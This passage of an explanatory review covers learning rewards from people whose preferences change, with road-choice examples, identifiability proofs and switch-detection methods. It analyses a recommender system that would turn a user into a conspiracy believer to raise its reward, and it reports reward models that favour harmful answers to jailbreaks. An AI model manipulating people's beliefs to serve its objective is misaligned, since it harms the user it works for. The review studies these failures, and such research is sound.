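So far the observer has watched the driver choose among all three roads. Suppose the observer instead asks the driver to choose between two of them at a time, equally often in each mood, and pools the answers without labelling them by mood. If the driver had one fixed reward and made Boltzmann choices, this would give the same result as watching trips, because the ratio between the probabilities of two roads doesn't depend on whether a third is available.

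The results diverge when the driver has two moods. The hurried driver values the ordinary road 1 unit less than the motorway and 3 units more than the scenic road, and so chooses it over the motorway in 27% of comparisons and over the scenic road in 95%. The relaxed driver chooses it over the motorway in 95% and over the scenic road in 27%. Averaged across the two moods, the driver chooses the ordinary road over each of the other roads in 61% of comparisons, and chooses the motorway over the scenic road in half.

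A reward fits these answers if it differs by log(0.61/0.39) = 0.45 between the ordinary road and the others, and weights of (0.90, 0.90) give this difference. The same driver, in the same two moods, now appears to like both speed and scenery.

| Basis of the reward | Weights | Motorway, ordinary, scenic |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the true rewards | (2, 2) | 2, 3, 2 |
| Pooled comparisons | (0.90, 0.90) | 0.90, 1.35, 0.90 |
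| Pooled demonstrations | (−0.65, −0.65) | −0.65, −0.98, −0.65 |

The two methods disagree because a trip records only the road that the driver took. The ordinary road is second best in both moods, so the driver rarely takes it, but comparisons also count its wins over the worst road. For the driver with weights of (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), the kind of feedback hardly matters, since comparisons give about (0.99, 0.99) and demonstrations give about (0.96, 0.96).

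The timing of the feedback matters too. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who judges a whole sequence after watching it probably does so from their final cognitive state. For example, a driver who sets out in a hurry may choose the motorway, then arrive relaxed and say that the scenic road would have been better.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what pooled comparisons produce in general. They use "hidden context" to mean any fact that affects a person's answer but is missing from the learner's input, such as who is answering, the day of the week or the month. A driver's unrecorded mood also fits this definition.

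They proved that the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to another one. For the driver with equal shares, the Borda count is 0.61 for the ordinary road and 0.44 for each of the other options.

The theorem requires the observer to have unlimited data and to draw the pairs uniformly at random from a finite set of options. The learner must be free to give each option any number, and must fit the Bradley–Terry model, which is Boltzmann choice between two options, with a small penalty on large numbers. The result guarantees only the order of the options, not the gaps between them. It doesn't cover surveys in which some pairs appear more often than others, or rewards that must be a weighted sum of features, although the road example is simple enough for two weights to fit the comparisons exactly.

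Siththaranjan and colleagues also express the Borda count as an average of percentiles. In each hidden context, an option gets a score for its rank among all the options, and the Borda count averages these scores over the contexts. An option that ranks first by a tiny margin in one mood gets the same score there as one that ranks first by a huge margin, so strong preferences tend to count for less than they would in an average of rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad. It harmed the low-income students, but it also stops people with the most extreme preferences from dominating the result.

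In the road example, the ordinary road is the clear winner only because the driver makes random mistakes. Without mistakes, the driver would choose the ordinary road over the motorway only on relaxed days and over the scenic road only on hurried ones. Choices between each pair would split evenly, and all three roads would tie. The ordinary road leads because the driver makes more mistakes between roads of similar value, so the recorded choices contain some information about the size of the gaps in value.

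Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count gives the same order as the average reward when hidden context acts like noise that is independent and identically distributed across options and meets a mild condition on its shape. A change of mood doesn't act like such noise, because it raises the motorway's reward by the same amount as it lowers the scenic road's and leaves the ordinary road's unchanged. The order is still right for equal shares in the road example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

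They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the average rewards from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose the emergency driver answers every comparison without mistakes. If a unit of speed is worth 40 in an emergency, the ordinary road has the highest average reward, and if it is worth 400, the motorway does. The driver's answers are the same in both cases, so a deterministic method must return the same ranking for both and be wrong about one of them.

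An experiment with language models shows the effect pooling can have. The researchers used a public dataset in which people compared chatbot responses, judging helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

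| Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was nearly as good as the specialist on harmless prompts, where the two criteria rarely conflict. But it ranked the harmful response higher about a quarter of the time on jailbreaks, where they conflict directly. These criteria come from two sets of instructions to annotators rather than two moods of one person, but the learner has the same problem in both cases because its data don't show which standard produced an answer.

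### Roads that were not in the record

A mixed reward can fail when the options change, even if it reproduces every proportion in the record.

The reward learned from demonstrations starts to give wrong predictions when a road closes. If the scenic road is shut, it predicts that the driver will take the ordinary road on 42% of trips and the motorway on the rest. With the same mix of moods, the driver actually takes the ordinary road on 61% of trips, because the choice between the two remaining roads is the same as in the pairwise comparisons.

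The errors are larger on new roads. Suppose two roads open, a fast, scenic one with features (1, 1) and a slow, ugly one with features (0, 0). The fast, scenic road is worth 4 to the driver in either mood, and the slow, ugly one is worth 0. Under the learned weights of (−0.65, −0.65), the fast, scenic road scores −1.30 and the slow, ugly one scores 0. That is the highest score of all five roads, so a program that maximises the learned reward will always choose the slow, ugly road.

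The learned reward also gives wrong predictions. With all five roads open, it predicts that the driver will take the slow, ugly road on 37% of trips and the fast, scenic one on 10%. The true figures are 0.8% and 42% in either mood.

The original record showed no sign of this, because the learned weights fitted it perfectly. None of the original three roads was better than the others on both features, so the record could not show whether more of both is better. A designer who suspected a problem could forbid negative weights, but the fit would then stop at (0, 0), which scores all five roads equally, including the best and the worst. The reward learned from pooled comparisons does better here, scoring the fast, scenic road 1.80 and the slow, ugly one 0.

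### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the road example a machine affects only which road the driver takes. Carroll and colleagues give another example in which it affects the person. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural cognitive state. Each version of Bob has an opinion about both actions:

| Action | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
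|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

If the system scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at that moment, influencing him earns a higher total reward than doing nothing once there are at least three steps. Over two steps, influencing him earns −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it earns 100, compared with 30.

Now suppose that the system optimises a fixed average of the two reward functions, with weight p on natural Bob. The two actions score

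do nothing: 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

influence: −100p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 200p

Influence scores higher than doing nothing when p is below 200/310, or about 65%. At p = 0.6, for instance, influence scores −20 and doing nothing scores −34. The system would then turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though natural Bob has the larger weight, the system's reward is fixed, and changing Bob doesn't alter how it scores any action.

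Maximum-entropy IRL gives a different threshold. Suppose the observer has a record of Bob deciding for himself whether to look at such material, and natural Bob made a fraction p of these decisions. The reward gaps between the actions are 110 and 200, so at β = 1 natural Bob practically always declines and influenced Bob practically always accepts. The method learns a gap of log(p/(1 − p)) in favour of doing nothing, which changes sign at p = 0.5. At p = 0.6, the maximum-entropy system leaves Bob alone, while the averaging system influences him.

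Neither threshold is based on what is good for Bob. The 50% threshold doesn't account for how strongly either version of him feels, and the 65% threshold depends on the scale of the ratings. If influenced Bob stated the same preferences on a scale ten times larger, as −1,000 and 1,000, the average would favour influence unless natural Bob had about 95% of the weight.

Giving influence a score worse than −100 would not solve natural Bob's problem, because influenced Bob could exaggerate his scores too, and the numbers would grow without limit. Carroll and colleagues compare such exaggeration to strategic voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a related point about the Borda count, which is known to reward voters who misreport their preferences.

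The share of the record that comes from each cognitive state can also change. Suppose a record covers ten months, and Bob was in his natural cognitive state for six of them. A system trained on it with maximum-entropy IRL does not influence him. Then a friend draws him into conspiracy theories for three months, which lowers natural Bob's share to 6/13, or 46%. If the designer retrains the system on the longer record, it starts to influence Bob, and every later recording will come from influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may not undo this kind of lock-in, because the person may repeat the preference that the system now maintains.

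### Would knowing every reward settle the question?

Carroll and colleagues assume that the observer already knows each state-specific reward and how the person moves between cognitive states, which removes all these problems of inference. They then compare eight objectives that a machine could serve. The table gives the best policy under each objective for two of their examples, with Bob starting in his natural cognitive state.

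| Objective | What scores the path | Bob | Derek the poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The cognitive state at each step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | The last cognitive state | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The first cognitive state | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural shifts | The cognitive states that would have occurred without the machine | Do nothing | Influence |
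| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the machine may not alter the course of cognitive states | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current cognitive state, for one step only | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One chosen cognitive state | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

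ParetoUD stands for "Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable". It picks a policy that passes its test and that no other passing policy improves on for one cognitive state without being worse for another.

Apart from privileged reward, whose result depends on the designer's choice, only two objectives avoid influencing both men, and they do so by being very cautious. They would also stop an automated trainer from ever nudging the tired Diana to exercise. ParetoUD does sometimes allow the machine to act. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the machine may encourage either career. When a person's preferences differ more deeply between cognitive states, doing nothing may be the only option. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they considered either permits undesirable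 influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The comparison of Bob and Diana is a stronger argument than the list of eight objectives, since someone could always propose a ninth. The two examples have the same actions, transitions and rewards, apart from the name of one action, which is "show conspiracy theories" for Bob and "nudge" for Diana. Any rule that uses only the actions, transitions and rewards must therefore treat them alike. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the system should leave Bob alone needs information that the state-specific rewards don't contain.

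A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, influencing Bob is right too, even if it seems odd. But this assumes that the two Bobs' ratings are comparable. Another reply is that the description is incomplete, because Bob's new beliefs may be false while Diana's new energy is real, and a fuller model would include this difference. Carroll and colleagues agree that the missing information is part of the problem, but doubt that anyone could collect all of it in practice. Their argument therefore shows that the rewards alone are not enough to decide whether influencing Bob is right, but leaves open whether further facts would be.

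The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed making decisions by a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. Carroll and colleagues call this a significant step forward, but they object that the choice of weights remains open and that reassessing the weights at every decision can make a plan inconsistent. In the calculation for Bob, the result depended entirely on the choice of p.

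Kanwal and Tran agree that the rewards alone leave the question open, and try to supply what is missing. In their position, which they call Constructive Alignment, a machine should improve an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole path, subject to five constraints:

- the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict;
- the person should endorse the path from their final cognitive state;
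- the machine may shift preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed, compared with a baseline;
- the person's factual errors should not increase;
- the machine should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

These constraints could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. The fourth would block the conspiracy theories if they are false, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead anyone. The second wouldn't help on its own, because Bob endorses what happened to him after he has been influenced.

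Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for making inaction permissible in every case, but their own approach leaves the hardest choices to the designer, who must decide how much influence is too much and which baseline to compare it with. They suggest the baseline may be minimal intervention in some contexts but a human tutor in education. They describe the constraints as "not uniquely correct" and as normative choices that designers should state openly.

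Their machine would also have to use behaviour, feedback and language to estimate what the person prefers and believes at each moment. It can't get those estimates from a mixed reward, which is the same before and after Bob becomes a believer.

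## Can the data show that the reward changed?

The record doesn't include the driver's mood, but a change of mood might still affect the recorded trips. A standard method might fit them badly, or the driver might take the same road several days running. These signs are weaker evidence of a change than they seem. A flexible enough fixed reward function can exactly reproduce any totals for how often the driver took each road. The order of the choices rules out the simplest fixed rewards, but habit, impatience and poor judgement can also produce ordered patterns. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about the driver or collect another kind of evidence.

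### A fixed reward for any set of totals

In the café example, the pooled policy gave each action its overall frequency in each environment state. A single driver who followed that policy on every trip would visit the same places and take the same actions, equally often on average, as the driver with two moods. To check this, let ρ(s′) be the probability that a trip starts at s′. Every visit to s′ is either a start or an arrival from somewhere, so the expected visits in cognitive state k satisfy

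d_k(s′) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d_k(s) π_k(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

Now multiply by the share α_k and add up over the cognitive states. Write d̄ for the pooled visits. By definition, the pooled policy π̄ satisfies d̄(s) π̄(a | s) = Σ_k α_k d_k(s) π_k(a | s), so the sum becomes

d̄(s′) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d̄(s) π̄(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

This is the equation for one driver who always follows π̄, and for γ below 1 it has only one solution.

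A fixed reward can also make this policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for a person who maximises reward plus entropy. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and pick any number V(s) for each environment state. With β = 1, exactly one reward function makes π optimal and V(s) the value of each environment state:

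r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × the expected value of V(s′)

The formula is easy to check when every V(s) is zero. Each action's reward is then the logarithm of its probability. The exponentials of these rewards are the action probabilities, which sum to 1. The value of each environment state is therefore log 1 = 0, as assumed, and Boltzmann choice reproduces π.

For the pool with equal shares, the formula gives the three roads rewards of −1.00, −1.33 and −1.00. Adding 0.35 to each gives the mixed reward of −0.65, −0.98 and −0.65. At the motorway café, where 10.9% of drivers stop, the formula gives −2.22 for stopping and −0.12 for driving on. These rewards fit the data perfectly at both places, although no driver ever had them.

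V can be chosen freely, with one number for each environment state, so the data also never determine a unique reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues, and stresses that it holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to environments with infinitely many states.

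A fixed reward is easier to refute when the environment changes. Two sufficiently different environments can identify a shared reward, but the policies may also fit no common reward, a possibility that Cao and colleagues' proof allows for. In the earlier example of closing the scenic road, the driver takes the ordinary road on 61% of trips instead of the predicted 42%. After 100 trips, the observed share would typically be almost four standard errors above the prediction. That would be strong evidence against a fixed reward combined with Boltzmann choice, but the observer couldn't tell which assumption had failed.

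### A poor fit can look like carelessness

A reward with few features can't match every policy, so it may visibly misfit a mixture of policies. For instance, a model with one feature for all the cafés predicts the same stopping rate on every road. But if the observer also estimates β, fitting the driver as more random can reduce the misfit.

In the pool with equal shares, an observer who rules out negative weights estimates weights of (0, 0), which is equivalent to a β of 0. In the pool with 80% hurried trips, if the weights are fixed at the hurried driver's (4, 0), the best estimate of β is about 0.34. The driver's true β is 1 on every trip in both pools.

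*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a low β as a warning that the true reward is missing from the candidates. In one example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate rewards includes the distance to the table, so the push looks unlikely under all of them. The robot updates its beliefs about the weights and β together, so it assigns a low β to every candidate instead of settling on the least bad one.

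The warning doesn't show what caused it. Bobu and colleagues assume the person has consistent preferences, so they interpret a low β as a sign of a missing feature, but a change of mood or real carelessness would also lower β. They point out that the warning can also fail to appear, because a robot may explain an unfamiliar wish fairly well with the rewards it has and treat the rest as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the candidate rewards become more flexible, and see no remedy except much more input from the person.

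### What the order of choices adds

The maximum-entropy likelihood doesn't depend on the order of the trips, but the observer can use the order to test whether the reward changed. Suppose a driver chooses between roads A and B, taking A 90% of the time in one mood and 10% in the other. The moods are equally common, so the pooled policy takes each road half the time. If the mood stays the same for two trips, the driver repeats the first choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A driver who followed the pooled policy would repeat it 50% of the time. With 25 pairs of trips, the difference is more than three standard errors.

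How well the test works depends on how long moods last. If the mood changes between trips with probability 45%, which is within the range Hausladen and colleagues estimated for their Switchers, the driver repeats a choice 53% of the time. An observer would need about 1,000 pairs for that rate to be two standard errors above 50%. If each trip's mood is independent of the last, the rate is exactly 50%, and the observer can't detect the moods from the order of choices, however much data there is.

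A high repeat rate doesn't prove that the driver has moods either, because a driver with one fixed reward might like to repeat their last choice. If the environment state includes the previous road, a bonus of 1.52 for taking it again gives a repeat rate of 82%, since log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52.

Economists call this the problem of telling heterogeneity from state dependence, a distinction closely associated with James Heckman. Heterogeneity here means that the driver has different moods, which are unrecorded and last for several trips. State dependence means that taking a road makes the driver more likely to take it again.

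Longer sequences separate the simplest versions of the two explanations:

| Three choices | One mood throughout | Bonus for repeating | Pooled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 73.0% | 67.2% | 25% |
| Two the same, then a change | 9.0% | 14.8% | 25% |
| A change, then two the same | 9.0% | 14.8% | 25% |
| Away and back again | 9.0% | 3.2% | 25% |

If the driver's mood stays the same across three choices, a choice that differs from the other two is equally likely to come first, second or third. A driver who likes repetition rarely goes from A to B and straight back, because that means giving up the repetition bonus twice.

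A slightly more complicated habit removes even this difference. Suppose that after two matching choices the driver makes the same choice again 89% of the time, and that after two different choices they pick either road with equal probability. This driver's choices match the "one mood throughout" column exactly. The observer can do the same for any ordered record by putting the whole history into the environment state, as Carroll and colleagues do, and using Cao and colleagues' formula to turn the probability of each choice after each history into a fixed reward. Such a reward is no more useful for prediction than before, but its existence means that the order of the choices alone can't rule out every fixed reward.

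An experiment could distinguish habit from changing moods. Suppose the road authority closes road A on randomly chosen days, so the driver has to take B. If the driver has a habit with an 82% repeat rate, they will take B again the next day 82% of the time. If they have moods instead, the forced trip reveals nothing about their mood, and they will take B only 50% of the time. The test works only if the closure doesn't alter the driver's mood.

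### Impatience and false beliefs

A person can also abandon a plan without any change in their reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits, and 0 for going home. The person uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

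Before joining, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away. Carrying on is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home, even though all four rewards are unchanged.

Standard IRL can't explain this record without assuming that the demonstrator made a mistake or that the reward changed. With the usual discount factor γ, the plan's value before joining is −1 plus γ times its value afterwards, so if exercise isn't worthwhile at the gym, the membership wasn't worth buying. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that exponential discounting, the kind that uses γ, is the only form that never produces such reversals of preference. They also cite behavioural studies in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does.

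*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds this kind of impatience into the inference. Its model calculates how probable different combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting are, given the person's actions. In one example, Alice heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences, but she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

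Including this kind of impatience in the model can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the walker goes to the doughnut shop twice and once takes Beth's detour to the café. A model without the impatience infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the walker preferred the café, but with a reported margin of 7 points, that figure is compatible with an even split.

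Other experiments in the same paper show how much the explanation depends on background information. When participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café twice before, they favoured temptation. Without that background, they often suggested false beliefs, such as that Alice might not have known about a closer doughnut shop, or that Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The model also rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation in this case.

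The place where a person changes her choice and the detours she takes can help separate impatience from a change of reward. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that she will give in whenever the temptation is close enough, so the reversal should occur at about the same place on each trip, whereas a mood can change anywhere. A detour like Beth's is more ambiguous. It suggests that she expects to choose differently near the shop, but she might expect this because she knows her mood will change.

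A standard method that doesn't model impatience can infer the wrong reward even when the person never reverses a plan. Zatezalo (2023), in *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, fitted maximum-entropy IRL to simulated agents that could collect a small, a medium or a large reward on a grid. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agents took the medium reward on 73% of their trips and the more distant large reward on 9%. The method recovered the large reward only when the discount factor was above 0.95. This is a bachelor's thesis with acknowledged flaws in its simulation of hyperbolic discounting, but the result for ordinary discounting is what one would expect.

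### Can behaviour separate wants from judgement?

Noise, impatience and false beliefs can all make people act in ways we wouldn't expect from what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a "planner". A person's planner includes all their skill, bias and error. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy.

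The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy, so it fits any reward. Someone could therefore claim that the driver wants speed every day but has a planner that fails on Sundays, and nobody could refute this from a record of the driver's behaviour. Watching the driver in more environments doesn't help. Cao and colleagues could learn from a second environment only because they fixed the planner in advance.

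In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to a machine that manipulates a person. Suppose the person behaves differently after the manipulation. They may be rational throughout, with a reward that changed, or their reward may have stayed the same while the manipulation overrode their ability to pursue it. Both explanations predict the same actions. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories can likewise be read as a change in what he wants or as a loss of his ability to act on it.

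Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward. For a driver who always takes the motorway, three absurd accounts are all very short:

- The driver wants nothing, and the planner always takes the motorway.
- The driver gets a reward of 1 for whatever the observed policy does, and the planner maximises the immediate reward.
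- The driver gets a reward of −1 for whatever the observed policy does, and the planner minimises the immediate reward.

Any account must contain enough information to generate the policy, and these accounts contain hardly anything else, so they are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. For example, a program describing a driver who loves speed and chooses well is about as long as one describing a driver who hates speed and chooses badly.

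Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that a believable account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions about rationality on which people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers.

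The theorem concerns an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, so an observer who makes some assumptions may be able to infer more. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let a machine work out the rest. Evans and colleagues made progress by limiting their model to a few known kinds of bias. In the road example, an observer could assume that the driver is equally good at choosing roads on weekdays and Sundays. A switch to the scenic road would then have to come from a change in wants or beliefs. This assumption is reasonable for a commuter with a day off, but less reasonable for a driver at the end of a night shift.

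Evidence about how a person decides can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet. She could be doing this to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, so her action alone doesn't show which she wants. If she worked out from her cards that she would probably win, she wants the money, but if she judged from Bob's confidence that he had the better hand, she wants him to win.

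### Assuming that the reward rarely changes

Simplicity is more useful once the observer has settled on a planner. Shehab and colleagues assume that the person maximises reward plus entropy over a fixed number of steps and that the reward may change from one step to the next. Many reward sequences reproduce the same policy, so they look for one with the fewest switches.

The fixed number of steps makes it possible to test whether the reward stayed constant. The policy now has separate probabilities for each step, and Cao and colleagues note that a constant reward may not fit them all. If a driver faces the same three roads at every step and no choice affects a later one, a constant reward implies the same probabilities throughout. If choices do affect later ones, behaviour can change near the end even under a constant reward, because the person has fewer steps left to plan for. The method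 accounts for this before reporting a switch.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. Find the longest stretch, ending at the last step, that one constant reward can explain. Each candidate stretch requires solving a set of linear equations, and a binary search finds where the stretch must begin.
2. Record a switch at the beginning of that stretch, along with the value of each environment state there.
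3. Treat those values as the future that the person faces at the end of the previous stretch, and repeat until the first step.

Shehab and colleagues prove that taking the longest stretch each time always finds the smallest possible number of switches, in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The values each stretch leaves behind don't make the earlier steps harder to explain, because the observer can add the same c(s) to the value of each state s at every step of the earlier stretch. This changes the reward by c(s) − γ × the expected value of c(s′), which is the same at every step, and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

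The same freedom leaves the rewards ambiguous. The timing of the switches can be ambiguous too. When several sequences have the same number of switches, the algorithm returns the earliest possible switch times.

Recorded demonstrations give the observer only an estimate of the policy. Shehab and colleagues therefore put a margin of error around each estimated log probability and accept any reward sequence that stays within the margins. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and five true switches, using ten randomly generated reward sequences. The agreement score in the table is 1 when the intervals between switches are exactly right and averages 0 for random guesses.

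| Demonstrations | Average number of switches found | Agreement with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The method needs so much data because the margins are wide when there are few visits. If visits were spread evenly over the grid, 200,000 demonstrations would provide 8,000 visits to each square at each step. At the experiment's very cautious confidence level, the margin for an action with probability 0.2 would then be about 0.14. With 8 million demonstrations, it would be 0.02. The changes in reward were at most 0.1 to 0.4, so the wider margin could hide many of them. If the method finds no switches, the record may therefore just be too small. For comparison, the Pittsburgh taxi study had about 13,000 trips.

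The method also requires every demonstration to switch at the same step. This might suit a fleet of drivers who all finish work at five o'clock, but not a driver whose mood varies from trip to trip. If the driver faces the same independent choice at every step, and is hurried throughout half the trips and relaxed throughout the rest, the pooled policy never changes and the method finds no switches. If each driver instead relaxes at a random point during a ten-step trip, the share of hurried drivers falls gradually. With enough data, the method would then find a series of small switches between mixed rewards, although each driver switched only once.

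### Assuming that the rewards share a few features

A reward that changes often may still be simple if it depends on a few features whose weights vary. Shehab and colleagues also study this case. Unlike most IRL methods, theirs doesn't need the designer to supply the features. They arrange the rewards in a table with one column per time step. If every column is a weighted sum of the same few features, the table's rank, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, is no larger than the number of features. A driver who alternates between the weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) produces a table of rank 2, however often they switch.

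Finding the table with the lowest rank is hard, so the method minimises a related quantity called the nuclear norm, which standard software can handle. This usually favours tables of low rank, but it lacks the guarantee that the method for few switches has. The features it finds also aren't unique. For example, the sum and difference of speed and scenery would fit just as well as speed and scenery themselves.

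In the test, an agent moved around the same grid, and how much it valued two places, home and water, drifted over time. The method recovered both features from the exact policy. Shehab and colleagues then moved the learned rewards to a grid with barriers and compared how well the resulting policies predicted the agent's behaviour there. The method's rewards gave an average log-likelihood of −1.252, almost the same as the −1.250 for the true rewards. A constant reward from maximum-entropy IRL scored −1.324, even though it had the true features. An earlier method for drifting rewards did worse than the constant reward on this grid, at −1.355, but better on a second grid where some squares were hard to leave.

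These results show that the assumption helps when it is true, since the simulated agent had only two features. The agent also followed the assumed planner exactly. A person who grew careless during the recording would also produce a changing policy, and the method would attribute that change to the reward.

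## What if the person is learning rather than changing what they want?

A driver who has just moved to a town may keep changing roads while wanting the same thing every day. Suppose the driver is always in a hurry, but a neighbour has told them that the scenic road is the fastest. They expect rewards of 0, 3 and 4 from the motorway, the ordinary road and the scenic road, while the true rewards are 4, 3 and 0. With β = 1, they take the scenic road on 72% of trips until they discover the mistake after a few weeks, and then they take the motorway on 72% of trips.

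A driver who loved scenery at first and then became permanently hurried would produce the same record. The probability of choosing a road at time t is proportional to

exp(β × R̂_t(road)) for the learner

exp(β × R_θₜ(road)) for the driver whose wants change

If the person is learning, R̂_t is their current estimate of a fixed true reward R*. If R̂_t equals R_θₜ at every step, every possible record has the same probability whether the person is learning or changing what they want.

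Carroll and colleagues define the cognitive state broadly enough to cover both drivers, because they include beliefs in it. But a navigation app has to distinguish between them. In the early weeks, suggesting the motorway would have helped the newcomer but annoyed the driver who loved scenery. The Shenzhen taxi drivers whose earnings rose were probably more like the newcomer.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) uses one mathematical model for both learning and changes in what a person wants. A person operating a robot arm has an internal parameter that changes with experience, and their actions depend on its current value, with some randomness. The parameter can stand for the person's preferences, their goal or their beliefs about how the arm moves. The researcher has to decide which of these it represents before fitting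 the model.

A small calculation with their model shows why the data may not reveal whether the person is learning or wants something different. Suppose that at each step the operator minds the squared distance to the target plus c times the square of the command, and believes that a command of 1 moves the arm by b. An operator with c = 2 and b = 1 gives commands that average half the remaining distance. An operator with c = 1 and b = 1.5, who minds effort less but thinks the arm is more responsive than it is, gives commands with the same average and the same random variation around it. If the operator's commands later average 62% of the distance, which fits c = 1 and b = 1, they could have come to mind effort less (c fell from 2 to 1) or have learned how the arm works (b fell from 1.5 to 1).

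Learning is harder to distinguish from a change in preferences when people are learning about their own tastes. Someone who tries several kinds of film and settles on thrillers may have discovered a preference they always had, or may have developed one by watching thrillers. The experiments on choice and preference suggest that the second can happen. Methods for demonstrators who are learning assume that there was a fixed reward to discover.

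### What a beginner's mistakes reveal

An observer who knows how someone learns can use changes in their behaviour as evidence of what they want. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested this on simulated demonstrators. Each learner kept a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, starting at zero. It made Boltzmann choices based on these estimates, and after each trajectory it moved the estimates for the actions it had taken towards new target values.

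Giles and Chan used three rules for the target:

- Direct evaluation uses the discounted reward that the learner actually collected from that action to the end of the trajectory.
- Q-learning uses the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next environment state.
- TD(λ) blends the two, with λ = 0 giving Q-learning and λ = 1 giving direct evaluation.

The observer doesn't see the rewards but can work out what they would have been under each candidate reward function. For each candidate, the method replays the learner's updates and calculates how probable the next trajectory would be. Candidates that predict the changes in behaviour well become more probable.

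In the simplest example, action A usually leads to an apple and action B to a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes are swapped. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. Suppose ε = 0.5, so the action makes no difference. An experienced person knows this and chooses at random, which reveals nothing about their preference. A beginner who tries A and gets an apple will tend to repeat A if they like apples and switch to B if they don't.

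Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, β is 1, and the beginner takes the first result as their estimate for that action. They then repeat A with probability 73% if they like apples and 27% if they prefer bananas. The beginner's two trials provide 0.16 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle a fifty-fifty question. If the actions are completely reliable, the experienced person is more informative, because just one of their choices provides 0.47 bits. Giles and Chan also found that the beginner was more informative when ε was large and the experienced person was more informative when it was small.

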